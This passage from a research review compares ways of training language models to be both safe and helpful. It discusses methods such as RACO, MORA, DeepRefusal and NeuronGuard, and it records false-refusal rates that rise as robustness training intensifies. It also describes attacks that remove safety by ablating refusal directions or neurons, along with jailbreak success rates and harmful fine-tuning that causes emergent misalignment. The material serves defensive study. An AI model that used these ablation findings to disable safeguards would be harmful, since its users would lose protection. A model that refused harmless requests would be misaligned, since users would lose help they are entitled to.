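The first goal gets worse under every method, and more so with clipping than with the unclipped correction. Clipping preserves the developer's chosen balance, so its help for a low-weight safety goal is limited. The plain weighted sum reaches the lowest weighted total.

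#### What the convergence guarantee promises

Chen and colleagues prove that, for smooth losses and a small enough step size η, the gradient of the weighted loss approaches zero. After T steps, the smallest squared length it has reached is at most

2L / (η(1 − c²)T)

where L is the initial weighted loss. Any point that training settles at is therefore a critical point of the weighted loss, where the goals' gradients cancel out when multiplied by the developer's weights. Such a point is also Pareto-critical.

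This guarantee doesn't show that RACO finds better compromises than a weighted sum, because ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss (the case c = 0) has the same guarantee with a tighter bound. With c = 0.8, the largest value in the experiments, the bound is 2.8 times as large as with c = 0. A second theorem shows that, with two goals, clipping gives a stronger guarantee of progress on the weighted loss than the unclipped correction does, but it doesn't show an advantage over ordinary gradient descent.

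The theorem also doesn't guarantee that every goal will improve, as the example shows. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a Pareto-critical point need not be Pareto-optimal. Their proof assumes that each gradient is computed from the whole dataset, whereas real training uses small random batches. It also doesn't cover performance on new prompts. Because of these limits, the case for RACO depends on its experiments.

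#### What happened in practice

One experiment trained models to write summaries that were both good and short. People preferred the longer summary in 60% of the 92,858 pairs, so the two goals conflicted in those pairs. With 80% of the weight on quality, a weighted sum of the two objectives and a method called AMoPO improved quality in Llama 3.1 8B but not conciseness. A third method, RACO, improved both. Improvement was measured by how strongly the model's probabilities favoured the right summary in new pairs.

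The safety results were more mixed. Chen and colleagues trained four models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, each with 4 billion parameters, to be helpful and harmless. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, compared RACO's replies with those of the same two rival methods. When helpfulness and harmlessness had equal weight, RACO won between 47% and 71% of comparisons, falling below 50% in three of the eight match-ups. When helpfulness had 80% of the weight, RACO won all eight match-ups, with win rates between 53% and 77%.

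All the reported percentages are multiples of 1/166, which suggests 83 or 166 test prompts. With so few prompts, chance alone would typically move a result by 4 to 6 points, so several of these comparisons are effectively ties. RACO also needed tuning, and the best c ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 depending on the model.

### Changing the prompts

Limits and corrected gradients both leave the training data unchanged. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* that the prompts cause much of the conflict. If a prompt asks only for something harmful, the safe reply is usually a refusal, which scores badly on helpfulness. Training on many such prompts can teach a model to refuse without teaching it to be helpful and safe in the same reply.

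They first checked whether the problem was a shortage of good replies. For each safety prompt, a model based on Llama 3 wrote 16, 32 or 64 replies. Over 30% of the replies received the lowest of five helpfulness scores, and sampling more replies didn't improve the distribution of scores.

Training on the best and worst of these replies gave a similar result. When the model learned one goal after the other, it answered at least 97.5% of harmful requests safely, but its helpfulness win rate fell from 50% to between 34% and 46%. Learning both goals at the same time worked better, with more than 99% of harmful requests answered safely and a win rate of 53% to 54%. Extra samples did not steadily improve the results in either case.

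#### How the rewriting works

Huang and colleagues' method, MORA, builds new prompts and preference pairs:

1. Find prompts on which the model's replies are, on average, unhelpful.
2. Use a language model to combine each one with a prompt that has a different purpose, producing several versions.
3. Sample replies to each version, and keep the version only if some replies meet the other goals and some don't.
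4. Among the replies that meet the other goals, choose the most helpful as the better example. Among those that fail, choose the least helpful as the worse example.
5. Keep the version with the largest gap in helpfulness between these two replies, and train on the pair with DPO.

For example, if a user only asks how to break into a neighbour's house, the model can do little but refuse. If the user also asks how to secure their own front door, the model can decline the first request and help with the second.

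Suppose the model writes four replies to this combined prompt. Two are safe, with helpfulness scores of 4 and 2, and two are unsafe, with scores of 5 and 1. MORA pairs the safe reply that scored 4 with the unsafe one that scored 1. The first is both safer and more helpful, so training the model to prefer it doesn't sacrifice either goal. MORA avoids the conflict between the goals more than it resolves it, because it leaves out the unsafe reply that scored 5, the most helpful of the four.

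#### Gains in sequential and simultaneous training

Huang and colleagues trained models based on Llama 3 and Mistral 7B for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness in sequence. For MORA, 5,856 rewritten examples replaced the original safety data. The table gives the harmlessness rate, helpfulness win rate and truthfulness score, in that order, all in per cent:

| Model and helpfulness data | Plain DPO | OrthAlign | MORA |
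|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, UltraFeedback | 52.7, 70.9, 67.0 | 87.3, 71.6, 66.6 | 99.7, 76.6, 72.5 |
| Llama 3, HelpSteer2 | 51.9, 72.9, 66.5 | 91.3, 68.8, 67.7 | 99.9, 72.5, 71.0 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 27.1, 72.9, 66.6 | 78.0, 75.5, 65.3 | 99.2, 82.0, 69.4 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 39.2, 73.2, 66.0 | 88.1, 67.1, 65.3 | 90.0, 82.1, 66.0 |

OrthAlign, the strongest competing method overall, is designed to prevent interference by keeping the weight changes for different goals in separate subspaces. MORA's headline gains of 5% to 12.4% match its percentage-point leads over OrthAlign in the first row. Across all four rows, the lead ranges from 0.7 to 21.2 points.

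Huang and colleagues report that MORA beat the best rival by an average of 4.6 points when trained for harmlessness and helpfulness simultaneously. Most of the improvement was in helpfulness, where MORA scored 79.1% and the closest rivals 69% to 70%. On harmlessness, it scored 96.5% and they scored 94% to 95%. The true average gain may be larger, at 5.8 points, because MORA's two scores average 87.8%, not the 86.7% in the paper.

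Rewriting the prompts may explain only part of MORA's gains. MORA also trained on fresh replies from the model itself, while most of the methods it was compared with used existing replies. In the earlier sampling experiment, fresh replies to ordinary prompts were enough to raise harmlessness above 97%, but helpfulness stayed low. The rewritten prompts therefore probably explain more of MORA's gain in helpfulness than of its gain in harmlessness.

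The tests also don't directly measure how well the model handles prompts that mix harmful requests with ordinary instructions, which is what MORA trains it to do. The harmlessness test uses plainly harmful requests, and the helpfulness test uses ordinary instructions.

### Does the conflict lie in the goals, the data or the optimiser?

Some conflict is inherent in the goals. For example, no reply can both fully satisfy a harmful request and be harmless, and a short summary can't contain everything that makes a longer one better.

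MORA's results suggest that much of the remaining conflict comes from the data, because it used ordinary DPO and still beat methods with more elaborate optimisers, including OrthAlign and MODPO. Adding safety goals also doesn't have to make a model less helpful. In Llama 3 with HelpSteer2, MORA's three-goal model had a higher helpfulness win rate (72.5%) than a model that Huang and colleagues trained with DPO for helpfulness alone (68.3%).

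Goals can also conflict in the reward model, before the language model is trained. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that a reward model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness often did much worse than those trained for only one. But the goals weren't simply opposed, because the harmlessness-only model did better than the helpfulness-only model on difficult helpfulness tests, which penalise replies that look useful but are misleading or imprecise.

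The evidence that the optimiser matters is weaker. Safe RLHF, MOPO and RACO all did better than weighted sums in at least some tests, but research on multi-task learning has found that such advantages can disappear when the weighted sum is well tuned. The RACO comparison is the cleanest, because its weighted-sum baseline used the same preference data and differed mainly in how it combined the gradients. RACO had a clear advantage on summaries and a smaller one on safety, which suggests that the optimiser contributes to the conflict, though probably less than the data.

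A direct test would train copies of the same model on either ordinary or rewritten prompts. Each set of prompts would be used in two runs, one with a carefully tuned weighted sum and one with a gradient correction. If rewriting made the gradients conflict less and removed most of the benefit of correcting them, the data would be the main cause of the conflict. Every run would need fresh replies, to separate their effect from that of rewriting. The main experiments here used models with at most about 8 billion parameters, so repeating the test with larger models would show whether a lack of capacity adds to the conflict.

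### Is training better than steering for several goals?

None of these training studies uses activation steering as a baseline. Huang and colleagues mention steering as an alternative, but they compare MORA only with other ways of training or merging models. The closest comparison in this group is between MOPO and PARM, which beat MOPO on harmlessness in the three-goal test. But PARM guides the model's writing without acting on its activations, so the comparison provides little evidence about steering.

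Nguyen and colleagues compared MAT-Steer, a steering method, with fine-tuning. MAT-Steer did better, but only on multiple-choice tests, and the comparison didn't include Safe RLHF, MOPO, RACO or MORA.

A fair comparison would use the same model, the same examples and a similar tuning budget for both approaches. It would set the same limits on false refusals and lost general ability, then measure each safety goal on new prompts, including jailbreaks. It should also include steering vectors learned from MORA's rewritten prompts, because otherwise an advantage for training could come from better data rather than from changing the weights.

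## Does broader fine-tuning make safety depend less on one direction?

Changing the weights may have another advantage over steering. If a model learns safety from many kinds of harm, reasons for refusing and phrasings of refusal, it might store safety in more places, so losing any one of them would matter less. In Labunets's experiment with OLMo, more varied refusal openings made ablating one direction less effective, which is some evidence for this.

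This hypothesis combines three claims: the training data were broader, the model uses more directions, and its safety is harder to remove. These claims need separate evidence, though researchers often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others. Training can make safety harder to remove without broader data, and a model that keeps refusing after an ablation may have several refusal directions or just one that the ablation missed.

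### Explained refusals and mixed safety data

Ordinary refusals are short and formulaic. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, argue that this concentrates refusal in a pattern of activations that is easy to remove. They trained three models on longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts, mixed with 5,711 ordinary instructions. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines to help and explains why helping would be wrong. The table shows how often each model refused harmful prompts before and after the removal of its main refusal direction:

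| Model | Original | Trained on explained refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

The training itself lowered scores on a general knowledge test by only 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points.

This is strong evidence that the retrained models are more robust, but not that their refusal uses more directions. Abu Shairah and colleagues measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Removing the main direction shrank this distance by 26% to 38% in the original models and by 10% to 18% in the retrained ones. But this distance, like difference in means, can't show how many directions refusal uses.

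The refusal may also have moved to later in the response instead of spreading across more directions. The researchers computed the direction from the prompt, at a point where an ordinary model is about to refuse. The retrained model is about to write an overview at that point and declines only later, so the direction may capture less of its refusal.

Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, compared versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose original training had included different safety data. The version trained on filtered text and harmful passages rewritten as educational ones initially refused more harmful prompts than any other, but ablation removed many of these refusals. The version that was also trained on example refusals and tags marking harmful content lost the fewest. The researchers conclude that combining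 these data spreads safety across the model's representations, but their evidence is only refusal counts, from 50 harmful prompts per version.

Their ablation may also have been weak. As described, the method centres the harmful and harmless activations separately before looking for the direction of greatest variation, which removes the difference between their means. Qwen 3 lost no refusals under this method, although Winninger found that ablating one direction had a large effect in the smaller Qwen 3 models.

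### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

Developers can also make safety harder to remove by disrupting it during training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepRefusal, a method that computes one refusal direction in advance and randomly ablates it while the model learns to refuse. It selects each layer with probability p, then each token in the selected layers with the same probability, so at p = 0.5 it ablates the direction in about a quarter of the activations. The training also includes replies that begin harmfully, so that the model learns to stop and refuse.

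They varied p in Llama 3 8B while keeping the data the same:

| p | Attack success after ablating the refusal direction | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

The data didn't change, so the large gain in robustness came from the training procedure. But the model also refused harmless requests more often, and at the highest setting it refused half of them. At p = 0.5, it scored 5.9 out of 10 for conversation quality, compared with 6.9 for the original model.

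Using more directions in training did not help. Ablation still had an attack success rate of 77.4% when Xie and colleagues gave each layer its own direction, and 75.8% when they recomputed the direction during training. They report that recomputed directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal, so the quality of the directions may matter more here than their number.

The trained Llama 3 also withstood the removal of refusal directions found by Wollschläger and colleagues' methods, which DeepRefusal had not used in training. Attack success fell from 90.6% to zero for an orthogonal direction and from 46.8% to zero for an independent one. This suggests the model no longer relied on any one of these directions, but Xie and colleagues didn't count how many it used. Results varied between models. Ablation attacks still succeeded 36.9% of the time on Llama 2 7B, and Mistral 7B answered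 73.5% of harmful requests disguised as code.

### How NeuronGuard works

*NeuronGuard* applies a similar idea to neurons, here meaning the individual numbers in a layer's activation. It is based on the premise that safety depends on a small share of them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) had found in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* that intervening on about 5% of neurons could restore 90% of a model's safety performance.

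The method adds a safety objective to ordinary fine-tuning and works in three stages:

1. Train a linear classifier at each layer to distinguish 750 harmful prompts from 750 harmless ones. Mark the 5% of neurons with the largest weights toward "harmful" as safety-critical, and repeat this every 200 training steps.
2. Train the model to refuse harmful prompts both normally and with the marked neurons set to zero.
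3. When the safety and task gradients conflict, correct one of them, chosen at random.

The safety loss for a harmful prompt has three parts:

L_safe = −log p(refusal) − log p₀(refusal) + KL(p₀ ‖ p)

Here p gives the model's normal output probabilities and p₀ gives those with the marked neurons disabled. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The total loss is L_task + L_safe.

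Because disabled neurons can't contribute to the refusal, training has to make other neurons produce it. If these become important enough, the next classifier marks them as safety-critical and training disables them too. This process is meant to spread safety gradually through the network.

#### Results and costs

The strongest attack in the tests disables neurons that support refusal. The table shows its success rate after fine-tuning on sentiment classification, along with accuracy on two of the four tasks that the researchers used for fine-tuning. Each cell compares an undefended model with one trained using NeuronGuard:

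| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Falcon 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 89% → 4% | 83% → 2% | 81% → 2% |
| Sentiment accuracy | 93% → 92% | 92% → 89% | 94% → 93% |
| Mathematics accuracy | 65% → 62% | 65% → 58% | 68% → 66% |

Five kinds of jailbreak succeeded 15% to 41% of the time without the defence and at most 1% with it. Accuracy fell by 1 to 7 percentage points across all four tasks.

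The main omission is a test of false refusals. The safety loss uses only harmful prompts, so only the developer's own task rewards the model for answering harmless requests. DeepRefusal caused many more false refusals when its training disruptions became frequent, so the near-zero attack success could be partly due to the model refusing too much.

NeuronGuard improved robustness while training the model toward a fixed refusal template, so it also doesn't test whether varying the wording of refusals helps. If Labunets is right, such uniform refusals should concentrate refusal in fewer directions.

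#### Did safety spread to other neurons?

Some results are consistent with broader fine-tuning making safety depend less on one direction. When the researchers marked the neurons only once, at the start, the neuron attack succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 4% when they updated the set. This suggests that the important neurons change during training. An attacker who repeated the search and removal five times succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 83% against an undefended model.

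Other results are harder to explain. Refusal training with no neurons disabled left the attack success rate at 71%. Disabling neurons during training without the Kullback–Leibler term gave 78%, so forcing other neurons to produce refusals wasn't enough. The full loss without gradient correction gave 80%, and sentiment accuracy dropped to 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping training stable. *NeuronGuard* doesn't compare the number of neurons that support refusal before and after training.

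The accompanying theorem doesn't establish a spread either. It assumes that an attack can succeed by exploiting any one of s safety neurons, each with probability α, which gives a chance of

1 − (1 − α)ˢ

For α = 0.1, this is 88% with 20 neurons and over 98% with 40. Under this assumption, spreading safety over more neurons would make an attack easier. The theorem's lower bound depends on the attacker being unable to reach the neurons disabled during training, but all neurons are active in the released model.

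### Many neurons can form one direction

Even if safety did spread to more neurons, it might still lie along one direction. Suppose a refusal direction has an entry of 0.1 for each of 100 neurons. If every neuron has an activation of 1, the component along this direction is 10. Disabling five neurons reduces the component to 9.5, while ablating the direction reduces it to zero. Such a model would withstand losing 5% of its neurons but still depend on a single direction.

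*Refusal Steering* (2025) conflates the number of sizeable entries in a vector with the number of directions. In an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, the ten largest entries of a steering vector made up only 1.9% of its total magnitude, which the paper takes as evidence that refusal isn't concentrated in a single direction. But a vector is one direction however many sizeable entries it has. NeuronGuard's tests remove neurons rather than directions, so they don't show whether its models depend on a single direction.

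Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) measured the spread over directions in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*. They studied three versions of Llama 2 7B: the standard chat model, one trained with disturbances to its input vectors, and one trained with disturbances to its activations at layer 4. They expected the layer-4 disturbances to disperse refusal. To check, they took the differences between activations on paired harmful and harmless prompts and measured how much of the variance lay along the leading direction. Dividing 1 by that share gives the stable rank:

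| Training | Share of leading direction | Stable rank | Refusals after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.4% | 2.0 | 20.4% |
| Disturbed inputs | 43.8% | 2.3 | 38.1% |
| Disturbed layer 4 | 54% | 1.8 | 16.9% |

Disturbing layer 4 made refusal more concentrated. The version with the highest stable rank kept the most refusals, which supports a link between more directions and greater robustness, but three versions of one model are too few to establish a general rule.

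These refusal rates come from ablating a direction computed from each model's own activations. The layer-4 version refused more often with the standard model's direction ablated than with its own ablated. Testing a retrained model only with the old direction can therefore make it look safer than it is.

### Can developers isolate safety in a subspace?

Some defences assume that safety occupies a fixed part of the weights. They find the main directions in which safety training changed the weights, treat these as a safety subspace, and control how later fine-tuning affects it. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such subspaces are specific to safety, using five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters.

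They first fine-tuned the models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, then kept only the part of each weight change that lay inside the subspace. The subspace contained about the same share of both changes, no more than a random subspace of equal size did. Yet the part in this subspace had a larger effect on behaviour, making maths-trained models better at mathematics and harm-trained models more harmful.

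They then fine-tuned on a mix of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data. In Qwen 2.5 3B, this raised maths accuracy from 61% to 73% and harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping only the part of the change inside the supposed safety subspace, which had half of the available dimensions, gave 65% accuracy and a harmfulness score of 1.69. A random subspace gave 64% and 1.57. Removing the supposed safety subspace reduced both accuracy and harmfulness, and it lowered accuracy more than removing random directions did.

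A third test compared the main directions in which different kinds of training changed the model's weights. If a safety subspace existed, harmful training and safety training should share it, since they have opposite effects on safety. But harmful training overlapped more with maths training than with general alignment training. Training aimed specifically at safety overlapped most with maths training.

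These results are a serious problem for defences that protect a fixed subspace. The subspace seems to contain directions in which the model learns effectively, whatever it is learning, so restricting changes there also restricts useful learning. Such defences can still help, since OrthAlign, which also relies on subspaces, produced much safer models than plain DPO. But developers can't assume that the protected subspace contains everything that makes a model safe, or that it contains nothing else.

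Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations on harmful prompts with those on mathematics problems and found that the two occupied overlapping subspaces. They conclude from all four tests that safety isn't linearly separable, but the activation test doesn't support so strong a claim, because two groups can occupy the same subspace and still be linearly separable. Suppose each activation has three numbers. The first two vary widely in the same way for all prompts, while the third is always 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. Both groups span the same three-dimensional space, but the sign of the third number separates them perfectly.

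A single direction can control refusal even if safety has no subspace of its own. In four models tested in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), ablating one direction cut refusal rates from 92–99% to 2–6%. But when the researchers weakened safety by fine-tuning, the weight changes were only 2.1 to 2.5 times as concentrated along that direction as along a random one. In a space with thousands of dimensions, this is a tiny share of the total change, so protecting the refusal direction alone would still allow almost all of it.

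### Do different kinds of harmful training leave different directions?

Research on fine-tuning with harmful data shows which kinds of variety in the data lead to different directions. Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated prompts, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Earlier work found that models trained on different harmful datasets shared nearly the same misalignment direction, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

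Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this agreement depends on the format of the data. They computed a direction for each fine-tuned model and compared them across layers:

| Training data compared | Model | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.04 |
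| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.46 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | Qwen 2.5 32B | −0.12 |

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice and on tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos produced similar directions when both datasets were conversational, even though their subjects have little in common. Rewriting the tastes as code made the directions almost orthogonal. The difference between directions also affected behaviour, since the model trained on medical advice became less misaligned when its own direction was ablated but more misaligned when the insecure-code direction was.

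An unpublished draft on an online forum reports a similar separation in Llama 3.1 8B. The average direction for bad medical advice was about 100° from the average for profane and malicious replies. However, steering with the profane and malicious directions also increased misalignment in models trained on bad advice, so nearly orthogonal directions can have related effects. The draft's evidence is weaker because it mostly rests on one training run per kind of data.

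There is also evidence that models fine-tuned on different harmful data become misaligned partly through the same components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, by how much they contributed to each model's misalignment direction. Three of the top five were the same in all three models. Restoring the original outputs of each model's top five heads cut misaligned replies from 39% to 23% for medical advice, from 51% to 13% for financial advice and from 42% to 11% for sports. Restoring random heads had much less effect.

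This fits Li and colleagues' results, because all three datasets consist of advice. It doesn't show whether a model trained on insecure code would use the same heads, and the test of replies used only nine prompts.

If safety training works similarly, adding more kinds of harm to the training data may do little to spread refusal across more directions when every example is a plain request followed by a standard refusal. Varying the format of the requests and replies could matter more. The comparison is uncertain because these studies examined how models learn harmful behaviour, not how they learn to refuse harmful requests.
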